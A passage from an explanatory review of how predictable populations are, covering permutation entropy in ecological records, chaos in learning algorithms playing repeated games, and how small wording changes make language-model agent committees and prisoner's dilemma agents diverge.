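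The researchers examined three records above the line. In one, a single wild prediction early in the test period had inflated the error. In another, the forecasts were poor throughout, perhaps because the model was wrong or the record too short. In the third, the forecasts missed a continuing decline. The researchers concede that uniformly poor forecasts are easy to notice without entropy. They think it is more useful when the error looks reasonable but something has gone wrong, especially when software forecasts hundreds or thousands of populations automatically. Records below the line may be worth checking too. One with a clear trend had such a small error that the researchers suspected overfitting, in which a model fits the random variation in its data as well as the real pattern.

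The weakness of this diagnosis is that the line reflects how well one family of models typically did, not how well the best possible model could do. If empirical dynamic modelling did badly on most of the 461 records, the line would be too high and poor forecasts would look normal. Garland and colleagues reduced this risk by fitting their curve to the best of four methods for each series, though they noted that other methods might do better.

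### Lost information, noise and short records

Permutation entropy measures new and lost information together and cannot separate them. Two populations' records may both score 0.8, one because the population is erratic and the other because someone counted it badly. Better counting would make only the second population much easier to forecast. Forecasts may therefore still have a good deal of room for improvement even when a record lies on the line.

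The 461 records provide little evidence about how much lost information matters in practice. The researchers expected laboratory populations to be easier to forecast than wild ones because their counting errors should be smaller, but found no difference in forecast error between the two.

Adding a high level of process noise to the logistic map largely removed the relation between entropy and forecast error. The same amount of measurement noise left the relation positive, though more scattered. Process noise is often the larger of the two in ecological records, so it is somewhat surprising that the relation held in the real data.

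Equal counts can make a very regular population look random. Suppose a population alternates between 40 and 80, and the forecaster builds words from every second count. Without noise, each word comes from three equal counts, either 40, 40, 40 or 80, 80, 80. Even tiny counting errors break these ties at random, so all six words become equally common and the entropy rises to nearly 1. Pennekamp and colleagues found the same effect in simulations of simple cycles. Using successive counts reduces the distortion in this case but does not remove it.

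Short records have the opposite bias and make entropy look too low. Six words give an entropy of 1 only if each of the six possible words occurs exactly once, so even white noise usually has a lower entropy in a record as short as the worked example. Pennekamp and colleagues say the method rarely works with fewer than 30 observations. Garland and colleagues give a stricter rule of thumb of about 100 observations for each possible word, or 600 for words of length three, which is 12 times the median length of the ecological records.

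Processing the data first can also change the entropy estimate. A steadily rising series with small wiggles may have an entropy of 0, but subtracting the trend may raise it to 0.6. Taking logarithms changes the weighted entropy, and filling gaps or adding species together can change both the weighted and unweighted forms. Pennekamp and colleagues therefore recommend calculating entropy from the raw record. They note that there is no generally accepted way to put a margin of error on the estimate, and suggest varying the word length and the spacing between values to see whether the result holds.

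### A test against white noise

*Detecting stochasticity in population time series* (Sen, Che-Castaldo and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial remedy, a test that compares a record's weighted entropy with that of randomly reordered copies of it. If the original's entropy is clearly lower, the population is more predictable than white noise. The copies have the same length and tied values as the original, so the comparison allows for much of the bias that length and ties introduce.

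In simulations with at least 30 time steps, the test detected chaotic or periodic populations almost every time. It could work with only ten years of data if there was an apparent trend. But it detected only about 10 per cent of populations that hovered around an equilibrium, no matter how long the record was.

The researchers also applied the test to records of 932 species. Among mammals, 28 per cent of the records were longer than 30 time steps and indistinguishable from white noise. The figure was 16 per cent for insects, 16 per cent for birds and 11 per cent for bony fish.

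A population that fails this test may still be easy to forecast for practical purposes. If it varies at random between 950 and 1,050 animals, past counts don't help predict whether next year's count will be above or below 1,000, but a forecast of 1,000 will always be within 5 per cent. The test also doesn't resolve the main ambiguity, because inaccurate counts can make a regular population look like white noise.

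### Entropy and the forecast horizon

Permutation entropy does not by itself give a forecast horizon, because it summarises a stretch of record without specifying how far ahead to forecast or how much error to tolerate. In theory, the two are connected for chaotic systems without noise. Garland and colleagues explain that such a system produces new information at a rate equal to the sum of its positive Lyapunov exponents, and that permutation entropy approaches this rate as the words get longer. In practice, noise also raises the entropy, and a record of 50 observations is much too short for long words.

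Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Ranking*, object that entropy measures suit predictions of the next symbol in a sequence better than numerical forecasts many steps ahead. They instead calculate how much of a future stretch of data a linear method could have explained from the past, and compare this with what the model achieved. Their measure matches the errors of modern forecasting models well. But it needs the future data, so it can only be used to assess a forecast afterwards, and it treats most nonlinear structure as noise.

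Scarpino and Petri (2019), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, came closer to measuring a forecast horizon. They calculated permutation entropy over increasingly long windows of weekly case counts for nine diseases in US states. Predictability was high in windows about as long as a single outbreak and fell as the windows grew. Short windows tend to have low entropy anyway, but random sequences generated from the same data did not show the decline. They concluded that the rules of transmission probably change over time, or that outbreaks depend on events far in the past. Measles in Texas supports the first explanation, since its entropy rose soon after vaccination began. The result shows how long a disease keeps to one pattern, which is related to, but not the same as, how far ahead it can be forecast.

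### Use on AI agents

Researchers still use permutation entropy to judge predictability. *EpiFlow* (2026), for example, applies it to wastewater and hospital data. But nobody appears to have applied it to a population of AI agents.

The nearest work measures other things. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) estimates how uncertain the next action in a log is, given the actions before it. For logs from SWE-agent, a programming agent, the uncertainty was 2.16 bits with no history, 1.06 given the previous action and 0.79 given the previous three. This comes close to measuring new information directly, but for agents working alone. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) calculates the entropy of the hours at which 20 agents were active on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That measure ignores the order of events, so it shows how concentrated their activity was, not how predictable it was. *Emergent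 Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a few agents' behaviour carries about their group's future. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates Lyapunov exponents for interacting agents that learn by trial and error.

Existing experiments would often be too short for permutation entropy. The groups that El and colleagues studied ran for eight rounds, hardly more data than in the worked example, and agents that keep their opinions from one round to the next produce many ties. Longer runs would give more data, but if the agents are still learning, each one keeps changing the conditions that the others face. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that comparisons with shuffled data can then fail.

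## Learning algorithms in repeated games

Researchers can calculate the Lyapunov exponent of a learning algorithm from its equations because its programmer knows the rules, whereas ecologists have to estimate a plankton community's exponent from a record because nobody knows its exact rules. The simplest agent population with a worked-out theory consists of two programs that play the same game repeatedly, each shifting towards the moves that have scored best. Their play may settle, cycle or become chaotic, depending on the game and on how quickly they learn and forget.

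### Rock-paper-scissors

*Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) studies two players of rock-paper-scissors. A player gains one point for a win and loses one for a loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. This game has exactly one, in which both players choose among the three moves at random with equal probability.

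The players in the model start elsewhere and learn from their payoffs. Let xᵢ be the probability that the first player chooses move i, let yⱼ be the same for the second player, and let A and B be the tables of their payoffs. The strategies then change according to

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ [(Bx)ⱼ − y·Bx]

Here (Ay)ᵢ is the average payoff of move i against the opponent's current strategy, and x·Ay is the player's average payoff over all their moves. A move that earns more than the player's average becomes more frequent, at a rate proportional to how often the player already uses it. Biologists use the same equations, called replicator equations, to model two populations that evolve in response to each other.

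Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, while the player uses all three equally. For the player, paper scores an average of 0.25 points a round, rock scores zero and scissors loses 0.25. The probability that the player chooses paper therefore rises by 1/3 × 0.25, or about 0.08, per unit of time, and the probability of scissors falls at the same rate. But as the player chooses paper more often, scissors scores better for the opponent, and the opponent's adjustment then changes the player's payoffs again.

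When ties in rock-paper-scissors score zero, the two players' strategies circle the equilibrium regularly without reaching it. Sato and colleagues then gave the first player a bonus for each tie and deducted it from the second player's score. With a bonus of 0.25 or 0.5 points, some starting strategies led to chaos and others to regular motion. Every chaotic path has a regular one right next to it, so they could not say in advance which kind a given start would produce. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) shows that ordinary rock-paper-scissors also becomes chaotic when each of three players faces the other two.

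### From exponent to horizon

Sato and colleagues published Lyapunov exponents for several starting points that differ only in how the first player splits half of their moves between paper and scissors. The table shows the forecast horizons that the formula gives for their exponents at a bonus of 0.5, for an error that grows from 0.001 to 0.1.

| Initial probability of paper | Lyapunov exponent | Horizon in units of time |
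|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0616 | 75 |
| 0.02 | 0.0350 | 132 |
| 0.03 | 0.0281 | 164 |
| 0.04 | 0.0121 | 381 |
| 0.05 | about 0 | no limit from exponential growth |

Changing one starting probability by 0.04 thus makes the difference between a forecast horizon of 75 units and one that chaos does not limit, so a single horizon figure for this game would be misleading.

The number of rounds in a unit of time depends on the learning rate, β. If a program multiplies a move's weight by e^(β × payoff) after each round, and β is small, one unit is 1/β rounds. At β = 0.01, a horizon of 75 units is about 7,500 rounds. Halving β doubles the horizon in rounds, but the players' strategies also change half as fast.

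Real programs would probably have shorter forecast horizons. The equations assume that players make many moves between updates, so luck averages out. A program that updates after every round responds to whichever moves its opponent happened to draw, which adds process noise.

Averages are much easier to forecast than paths. Every path in the zero-sum game, even a chaotic one, has the same long-run average payoff as the Nash equilibrium. The overall pattern of play may also be easy to learn. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) describes equations fitted to a small amount of data from the game with a bonus of 0.25. Cross-sections of the paths generated by these equations were almost indistinguishable from the true ones, even though the game is chaotic.

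Sato and colleagues also argue that we should expect chaos from capable players. If one player's strategy follows a regular cycle, an opponent who can extrapolate it will exploit it, so the cycle should not last. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach the Nash equilibrium or become chaotic, because neither leaves a pattern to exploit. The argument is plausible for opponents, but players who gain from coordinating have good reason to stay predictable.

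### Adding forgetting

The players so far never forget. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, let old payoffs fade at a rate α and gave the players a sensitivity β to what they remember:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ { β[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay] + α Σⱼ xⱼ ln(xⱼ/xᵢ) }

The new term raises the probability of rarely used moves and lowers that of common ones, so it pulls the player back towards using all moves equally. Without forgetting, a set of nearby starting states always keeps its volume, in suitable coordinates, and so cannot shrink onto a resting point. With forgetting, the volume shrinks, and the players can end up at a resting point, in a cycle or on a chaotic attractor, which is a bounded set of states that they move through without ever repeating one.

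Sato and Crutchfield found convergence, cycles and chaos in rock-paper-scissors. They set α at 0.01 and the first player's payoff for a tie at 0.5, then varied the second player's. Play went into a regular cycle at 0.025 and was chaotic at −0.365. When the game was nearly zero-sum, the players could reach the Nash equilibrium. The largest Lyapunov exponent was positive over a significant part of the range they tried, so the chaos did not depend on one carefully chosen setting.

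### Games with many moves

Rock-paper-scissors might still be a special case. To find out what is typical, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random and gave each player 50 moves. In each round a player updates a score Qᵢ for every move:

new Qᵢ = (1 − α) × old Qᵢ + average payoff of move i against the opponent's current strategy

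The player chooses move i with probability proportional to e^(βQᵢ). The player weights all past rounds equally at α = 0 and considers only the latest one at α = 1. The parameter Γ is the correlation between the two players' payoffs. It is −1 in a zero-sum game and 0 when their payoffs are independent.

Play tended to settle when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly, and to cycle or become chaotic when the payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. The most complicated chaos occurred with long memories and a Γ of about −0.6, for reasons that Galla and Farmer say they do not understand. In such games a move could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for a long time and then suddenly become likely. An observer who had recorded play only before the change would have had no example of that move to learn from.

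In some games, however, play followed a complicated path for a long time and then abruptly settled, so a long erratic record does not guarantee that play will stay erratic.

The methods that ecologists use also fail when chaos has many dimensions. Simplex projection, for example, needs past moments that resemble the present. If resembling the present means matching it to within a tenth of the range in every dimension, a forecaster needs very roughly 10³ records for three dimensions but 10²⁰ for twenty. Galla and Farmer conclude that nobody could collect enough data to predict an opponent by analogy in the high-dimensional cases. They conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any algorithm that relies on past data. This conjecture is much less certain than the map, because their simulations use only one family of learning rules.

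They also compared their parameters with published fits to the behaviour of people playing laboratory games. The pooled data gave a ratio α/β of about 0.03, low enough to place people in or near the chaotic region when the game is not zero-sum. But the ratio varied widely between experiments, and the games had only a few moves.

### Games with many players

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to p players who all affect one another's payoffs. Simulation soon becomes impractical, since ten players with ten moves each need a table of 100 billion payoffs. The researchers therefore borrowed methods from statistical physics to calculate where play stops settling at a unique resting point in games with very many moves. When payoffs are unrelated and scaled to a standard size, the boundary is

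α/β = √(e(p − 1))

where e is 2.718. Play settles if players forget quickly enough, relative to how strongly they react, to keep α/β above this value. The required ratio is 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 16.4 for 100. Read the other way, players with a ratio of 5 would settle in a group of ten but not in a group of 11. Any fixed ratio fails once the group is large enough, and in this sense the stable region shrinks to nothing.

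According to the theory, any amount of forgetting makes play settle in a two-player zero-sum game, but a small amount is not enough when a zero-sum game has three or more players.

The researchers checked the theory with simulations of two to five players. The theory matched the simulations well for two players with 50 moves each. For five players with four moves each, it predicted the general trend correctly but also predicted instability in some games that settled, so small games may be more stable than the formula implies. Sanders and colleagues say most of the unsettled competitive games were chaotic, but they did not publish the exponents, partly because chaos is hard to tell from a long cycle.

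When players' interests are aligned, long memories make the outcome hard to predict for a different reason. Play settles, but it can settle at many different points, and the starting strategies determine which one the players reach.

Random payoffs are a reasonable way to study typical behaviour when one knows nothing about a game, but real markets and organisations have structure that random payoffs lack. The theory is probably most useful as a first step, for estimating whether play will settle from the number of players, the degree of competition and the ratio α/β, before trying to predict where it will settle.

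### Games that can reproduce any dynamics

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that a general theory of how learning in games unfolds would have to cover almost any system that follows smooth equations in a bounded region. For any such system, any tolerance and any finite length of time, there is a table of payoffs for which the replicator equations imitate the system to within that tolerance for that long.

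The proof starts by approximating the system's equations with polynomials and rewriting them as growth rates of imaginary species. These rates may contain products and ratios of several species' populations. The proof then treats each such combination as a species of its own, so species interact only in pairs. This gives the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of competing species and of predators and prey. A known transformation turns them into replicator equations, with one move for each species and one extra move that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

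Andrade and colleagues built a game from Edward Lorenz's three equations for convection, which are the most famous example of chaos. The game has 11 moves, and its players' strategies trace out Lorenz's butterfly-shaped attractor.

The players' regret fell quickly to zero while play remained chaotic. Regret is how much better a player would have done on average by sticking to the best single move. A developer who checks only that each agent performs well over time would therefore not notice that the population is unpredictable from day to day.

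The theorem shows that learning in games can produce dynamics like those of the Lorenz equations, but it gives no reason to expect them in any particular market. It does rule out a single forecast horizon for all learning agents, because their behaviour is regular enough to forecast far ahead in some games and chaotic in others, where forecasts soon fail.

### Learners that change what they predict

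Agents can also influence one another without playing an explicit game. If many navigation apps predict a traffic jam, drivers avoid the road and the jam may not form. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies learners that all predict the same outcome and repeatedly retrain on data that their predictions have changed. Each learner pushes the outcome away from its prediction with a certain strength, and the sum of these strengths, L, is the learners' collective influence.

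In the simplest case each model has two features, and a single number p gives the weight on the first. If all the learners start with the same model and learn at the same rate, p changes from round to round as follows:

next p = p / (p + (1 − p) e^(a(p − b)))

Here b is the value at which no learner can improve its model, and a increases with both the learning rate η and the collective influence. In the simulated example, b is 0.7 and a is 20η(1 + L).

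Each round multiplies a small deviation of p from b by 1 − ab(1 − b), which is 1 − 0.21a in the example. At a learning rate of 0.05, a equals 1 + L, where L is the collective influence. When L is 4, the factor is −0.05 and the deviation almost disappears in one round. When L is 14, the factor is −2.15, so the deviation changes sign and more than doubles each round. The learners overshoot because they all correct the same error at once. The deviation cannot grow forever, because p must stay between 0 and 1, so p jumps erratically instead. In the simulations, it did so even when the learners had only noisy estimates of their errors.

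Piliouras and Yu proved that for any fixed learning rate, however small, chaos appears once the agents' collective influence is large enough. Adding learners is one way to reach that level. An operator who controls one agent therefore cannot choose a safe learning rate without knowing how much influence all the others have.

This proof uses Li–Yorke chaos, a weaker definition of chaos than a positive Lyapunov exponent. It requires only an uncountably infinite set of starting points, any two of which lead to paths that keep coming arbitrarily close and separating again. Paths from typical starting points may still be regular. For example, the logistic map at a growth rate of about 3.84 is chaotic in this sense, yet almost every starting value settles into the same three-step cycle. The theorem shows that complicated paths exist, but calculating a forecast horizon would require Lyapunov exponents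 for typical starting points.

### Unpredictable paths with predictable averages

*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) drops the simplifying assumption that all learners are identical. It studies a very large population that repeatedly divides itself between two options, such as two roads that become slower as more agents use them. Each type of agent has its own starting preference and learning rate. The population settles if every type learns slowly enough, but it is chaotic in the Li–Yorke sense if every type learns fast enough and the two roads do not fill up in exactly the same way.

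Even then, the long-run average share of agents on each road converges to its equilibrium value, whatever the starting preferences and learning rates, which makes it a good target for an endpoint forecast. The average for a single type of agent may not converge to its equilibrium value.

The average can also hide longer delays. Suppose that at equilibrium 30 per cent of agents use the first road, and that the delay on each road is proportional to its traffic. If the share alternates between 10 and 50 per cent, the average is still 30 per cent, but the population's total delay is about 19 per cent higher, because more agents are on whichever road is congested. Bielawski and colleagues also found higher total delays in their simulations once the equilibrium became unstable, although the chaotic cases sometimes produced less delay than the regular cycles.

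Letting agents vary their learning rates does not necessarily prevent chaos. In *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) found that Li–Yorke chaos persisted among agents that learn faster when both roads have performed about equally well and slower when one is clearly better.

### What restores stability

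Slow learning is the most general way to avoid chaos in these models, but the structure of a game can also rule it out. *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2022) proves this for games in which every player has two moves and at most one other player affects each player's payoff. One example is a supply chain in which each firm responds only to the one before it. Under a broad class of continuous learning rules, play in such games may cycle but never has a chaotic attractor, regardless of the payoffs or the number of players.

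Their result extends a classical theorem about systems with two variables. Paths on a flat surface cannot cross, so their long-run behaviour can be no more complicated than a cycle. This holds only if learning is smooth. When players update in discrete steps, the paths can jump across one another, and *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports chaos with only two players and two moves each.

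Sparse connections also help. Sanders and colleagues assumed that every player affects every other, which is rarely true of large populations. In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) placed the players on a network in which each has the same number of neighbours. Stability depended on the number of neighbours, not the total number of players. A designer could in principle keep adding agents without making chaos more likely, as long as each new agent interacts with only a few others. Like the earlier theory, this result is exact only for games with very many moves, though experiments with smaller games agreed with it. The analysis does not cover networks in which a few agents have far more connections than the rest.

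Exploration, the tendency to try moves that do not currently look best, has the same stabilising effect as forgetting. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023) found in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* that even mistakes can suppress chaos and lead players to the Nash equilibrium.

Exploration can stabilise learning, but increasing it generally moves the resting point away from the Nash equilibrium and towards choosing every move equally often. At the extreme, the players' strategies are perfectly predictable because the players ignore their payoffs.

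### Language-model agents as learners

Pricing algorithms that learn from their own profits resemble these learners more closely than language-model agents do, because a language-model agent's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use. The text it reads does change, such as the history of a conversation or notes from earlier rounds. If that text includes past payoffs, the agent may still shift towards moves that earned high payoffs, and the learning equations might approximately describe its behaviour.

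The limit on how much text a model can read would then favour stability, because old results drop out or shrink to a summary, which is a kind of forgetting. But an agent that reacts strongly to the latest result has a high β, which favours instability. The outcome depends on the ratio of the rate of forgetting to β. Researchers could estimate this ratio by fitting a learning rule to the agents' play, as economists have done for people. Without such estimates, nobody can place a population of language-model agents on Galla and Farmer's map.

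However, a fitted rule might not stay valid for long. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* objects that people change how they learn as a game goes on. This objection is probably stronger for language-model agents, which may recognise a cycle and abandon it, or message the other player to propose a deal. Process noise from sampling may also make a forecast unreliable before chaos does.

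Language models do learn in the ordinary sense when companies train new versions, partly on data that earlier models helped to create. Piliouras and Yu's model is the better analogy for this process, with each round of training as one step. Their theorem does not apply directly, because it concerns simple linear models and outcomes that move against the predictions. But it suggests tracking how strongly all the models together influence the data they will learn from. The steps are also long. If companies trained new versions every three months, a horizon of five steps would be more than a year.

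## Language-model committees and the effect of small changes in wording

A setting called the temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the word with the highest probability. If the hardware also repeats its arithmetic exactly, a group of agents becomes a system with fixed rules and no process noise. Researchers can then measure whether a small difference at the start dies out or grows.

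Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested how small changes in wording affect committees of five language-model agents that discuss a policy question and then make a joint recommendation. Developers often use such committees in the hope that the members will correct one another's mistakes. Rerunning a committee on identical text reproduced the discussion exactly, but when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning, the discussions diverged and the committee often made a different recommendation.

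### Twenty versions of one question

The committees deliberated for 20 rounds on 12 scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. Each scenario had three options. In every round, an agent received the scenario, a table of the members' positions and the most recent arguments. It replied with its own argument and three numbers, adding up to 1, that showed how strongly it favoured each option.

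For the controlled test, the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on a single graphics processor. They used 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rephrased by AI and nine that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options.

The discussions diverged in nearly all the scenarios. The researchers measured the effect on decisions by fragility, the share of versions that did not lead to the most common recommendation. At a fragility of 0.60, for example, only eight of the 20 versions lead to the most common recommendation.

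A single model can also react to wording, so the researchers had the same agents judge each version once, without discussion. Fragility was often lower than with discussion, especially in scenarios where it had been high, but not in every case. Some of the sensitivity therefore comes from the model itself, and discussion usually adds to it.

### Measuring the divergence

To follow the drift, the researchers averaged the five members' preferences in each round, so that each run of a committee became a path of 20 points. The divergence D(t) is the average distance between all pairs of runs in round t:

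D(t) = 2/(R(R − 1)) × Σ ‖pᵢ(t) − pⱼ(t)‖

Here R is the number of runs, pᵢ(t) is the average preference in run i, and the sum covers every pair of runs. For example, two runs at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) are 0.14 apart. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of D(t) over rounds 3 to 20, and its slope serves as the Lyapunov exponent. If the slope is positive, the distance between runs grows by a roughly constant percentage per round.

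They also measured slopes for committees that ran on commercial services. In this test they kept the wording the same and ran the same committee about 20 times at a temperature of zero. The runs still differed, because users of such services do not control every source of variation. The table gives the slopes for one of the health scenarios, with the growth each implies.

| Committee | Slope per round | Growth over the 17 rounds fitted | Rounds for tenfold growth |
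|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times | 104 |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times | 43 |
| Several models, with roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times | 44 |
| Several models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times | 24 |

The growth is e^(17 × slope), and tenfold growth takes ln(10) / slope, as in the formula for the forecast horizon. The one-model committees used GPT-4.1-mini, and the others combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The roles were a chair and advocates for welfare, rights, equity and security.

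Assigning roles raised the slope when all the members used the same model and lowered it when they used different ones, so a designer cannot assume that more variety makes a committee either more or less stable. In this scenario, removing the role of the chair, who draws the arguments together, lowered the slope more than removing any other role. The estimates followed the same pattern in four other scenarios, though the evidence was strong in only one of them.

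### Why the slopes are not proof of chaos

Shimao and colleagues call their slopes operational indices of instability and say that they have not proved chaos. One reason for caution is that the space of preferences is small. Two runs can never be more than 1.41 apart, and the average over 20 runs cannot exceed about 1. If the runs are already 0.1 apart in round 3, that average can grow only about tenfold. With such a small range and only 18 points to fit, exponential growth is hard to distinguish from a steady rise or from a curve that is about to level off.

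The slope also describes an average, which a few runs can dominate. If 20 runs are all 0.01 apart and one moves to a distance of 0.5 from the rest, D rises nearly sixfold, although the other 19 are as close together as before.

The commercial services pose a more serious problem, because new random differences can enter in every round. If each run's preferences drifted at random and nothing amplified the differences, the distance between runs would grow with the square root of the number of rounds, and a line fitted to the logarithm of that distance over rounds 3 to 20 would have a slope of about 0.051. Two of the four slopes in the table are close to this figure and one is well below it. Only the runs of the committee with several models and no roles clearly separated faster than random drift would explain.

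The researchers regard the commercial runs as weaker evidence of amplification but stronger evidence of practical unreliability. The main evidence for amplification comes from the controlled test, where runs differed only in their initial wording.

### Shorter memories

If agents keep rereading earlier arguments, a small difference in one of them can influence the discussion repeatedly. To test this, Shimao and colleagues cut the window of past arguments from 15 to 3, and the slope fell in all four scenarios. Cutting the window to 1 also lowered the slope in both scenarios where they tested it. This agrees with the theory of learning in games, where forgetting helps play to settle.

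Shorter memory did not always remove the divergence. It may also lead agents to repeat earlier arguments or miss good ones, because they can no longer see them. The study did not measure whether the decisions got better or worse.

### How one word can redirect a discussion

A change in the question can affect the discussion only by changing something that an agent writes. At each step, the model scores every candidate token (a word or part of a word) and, at a temperature of zero, picks the one with the highest score. A slight shift in the scores can change this choice only if the top candidates are nearly tied. The new token then goes into the transcript that the other agents read.

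Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, tested this explanation on a five-agent committee discussing how to finance health care. They replayed a message exactly, then replayed it with a slight change to the model's internal state at one word and checked whether any of the next ten words changed. At least one did in 604 of 5,120 trials (12 per cent) at near-ties, and in none of 2,560 trials at clear choices.

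Some of these alterations were very large, up to the size of the internal state. But even with the two largest sizes excluded, the text still branched in 142 of 3,840 trials at near-ties, and in none of 1,920 at clear choices. Direction also mattered, as alterations designed to narrow the gap between the two leading candidates changed the text in 43 per cent of trials, compared with 2.5 per cent for those designed to widen it.

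The researchers followed 15 of the branches to the end of the 20 rounds. The wording stayed different in all 15, but the agents' preferences or decision changed in four, including three where the final decision changed. Many changes in wording don't affect the outcome because the other agents ignore them or would have reached the same view anyway.

The researchers selected the branches and caused them artificially, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often this happens in use. The experiment shows how one word can change a group's decision, but not how much the group adds to the effect, because the researchers did not compare the committee with a single agent writing alone.

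The same mechanism suggests that exponential growth poorly describes how texts separate. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside a single small model. In about 90 per cent of cases, the model at first wrote the same words as before, and the difference between the internal states sometimes shrank. Then one word changed, and the texts quickly moved apart. Exponential curves fitted this pattern badly, so the researchers also recorded the time until the first different word.

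How far ahead a committee can be forecast may likewise depend less on how fast small differences grow than on how soon a near-tie that matters to the decision comes up. Knowing the starting text more precisely would still help somewhat, since a smaller difference can reverse only closer ties. But two discussions might look identical for many rounds and then diverge within one, so early agreement between runs would be a poor guide to how long they will keep agreeing.

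Jaca and colleagues also varied how much of the preceding text the model could use while writing. With a very short context, the texts diverged almost at once. With a medium one, they never diverged, because identical new text filled the context and pushed the altered prompt out. With a long one, they diverged after a delay. This may partly explain why shorter memory makes committees more stable, but the comparison is loose because a committee's agents receive the scenario again in every round, so a change in its wording never drops out of their context.

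### Chaos in a language model's feedback loop

Researchers can find chaos in the strict sense in a language model only by changing how the model works. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and it normally picks one word at a time and takes it as input for the next step. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) instead fed back the average of all the words' lists, weighted by their probabilities. The prompt stays fixed and each average replaces the last. The state can therefore change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the usual definition of a Lyapunov exponent applies.

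Whether such a loop is chaotic depends on the temperature and on steering, which means adding a fixed push to the model's internal state. In one map of these two settings for a small model, about 30 per cent of the combinations were chaotic. Most of the others settled into repeating text, such as "is it is it". Jones proved that three of the repeating loops attract nearby states, so small enough differences die out. Without steering, 11 of 14 models still produced chaos at some temperatures.

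Jones then ran 192 chaotic and 192 repeating loops twice, changing only how the processor grouped the calculations. The grouping affects the order in which the processor adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. The most probable words eventually differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the repeating ones.

The chaotic loops also separated at about the time calculated from their exponents. With an exponent of 0.1 per step, for example, a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁵ should take about 300 steps to reach 1 per cent. In the typical loop, the actual time was about nine tenths of the calculated time. Jones made this comparison retrospectively, but it is still good evidence that the formula for the forecast horizon can work for a language model.

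These results depended on very precise arithmetic. With the coarser number format that Shimao and colleagues used in their controlled test, both chaotic and repeating loops separated within a step or two.

Jones says that agents with growing transcripts are a different kind of system. Ordinary text generation also seems less sensitive to rounding. On 256 school mathematics problems, a change of grouping altered 21 per cent of the answers from a method that feeds averages back, but only 2.3 per cent of those from ordinary step-by-step reasoning at a temperature of zero. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the averaging method solved fewer than a third of the problems, while step-by-step reasoning solved 89 per cent. Even a rate of 2.3 per cent for one model could matter in a committee, where five agents write 100 messages in 20 rounds and each message can affect later ones.

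### Rewriting an agent's persona

Wording can also change what a population does on average. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of agents play the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. In each round, the players score 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player scores 5 and the other scores 0.

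Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player that looks for patterns to exploit and tries to maximise its long-term payoff. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time when this persona was written in ordinary prose, but only 23.0 per cent of the time when it was written as bullet points.

The bullet points did not mean quite the same as the prose. For example, they made "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction, which may have encouraged defection. But cooperation was back at about 97 per cent when almost exactly the same phrases appeared in a table, so the layout must have had a large effect by itself.

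To see what interaction between agents added, the researchers also had each agent play against four simple programs, such as one that always defects and one that copies its opponent's last move. The table shows how much a change of format altered the cooperation rate, in percentage points, when agents played each other and when they played the programs.

| Model | Prose or bullets, against programs | Prose or bullets, against each other | Prose or table, against programs | Prose or table, against each other |
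|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Interaction amplified the effect of changing prose to bullets in three model families and damped it in DeepSeek. It strongly damped the effect of changing prose to a table in GPT-5.2 and Claude, so the same model can amplify one change of format and damp another.

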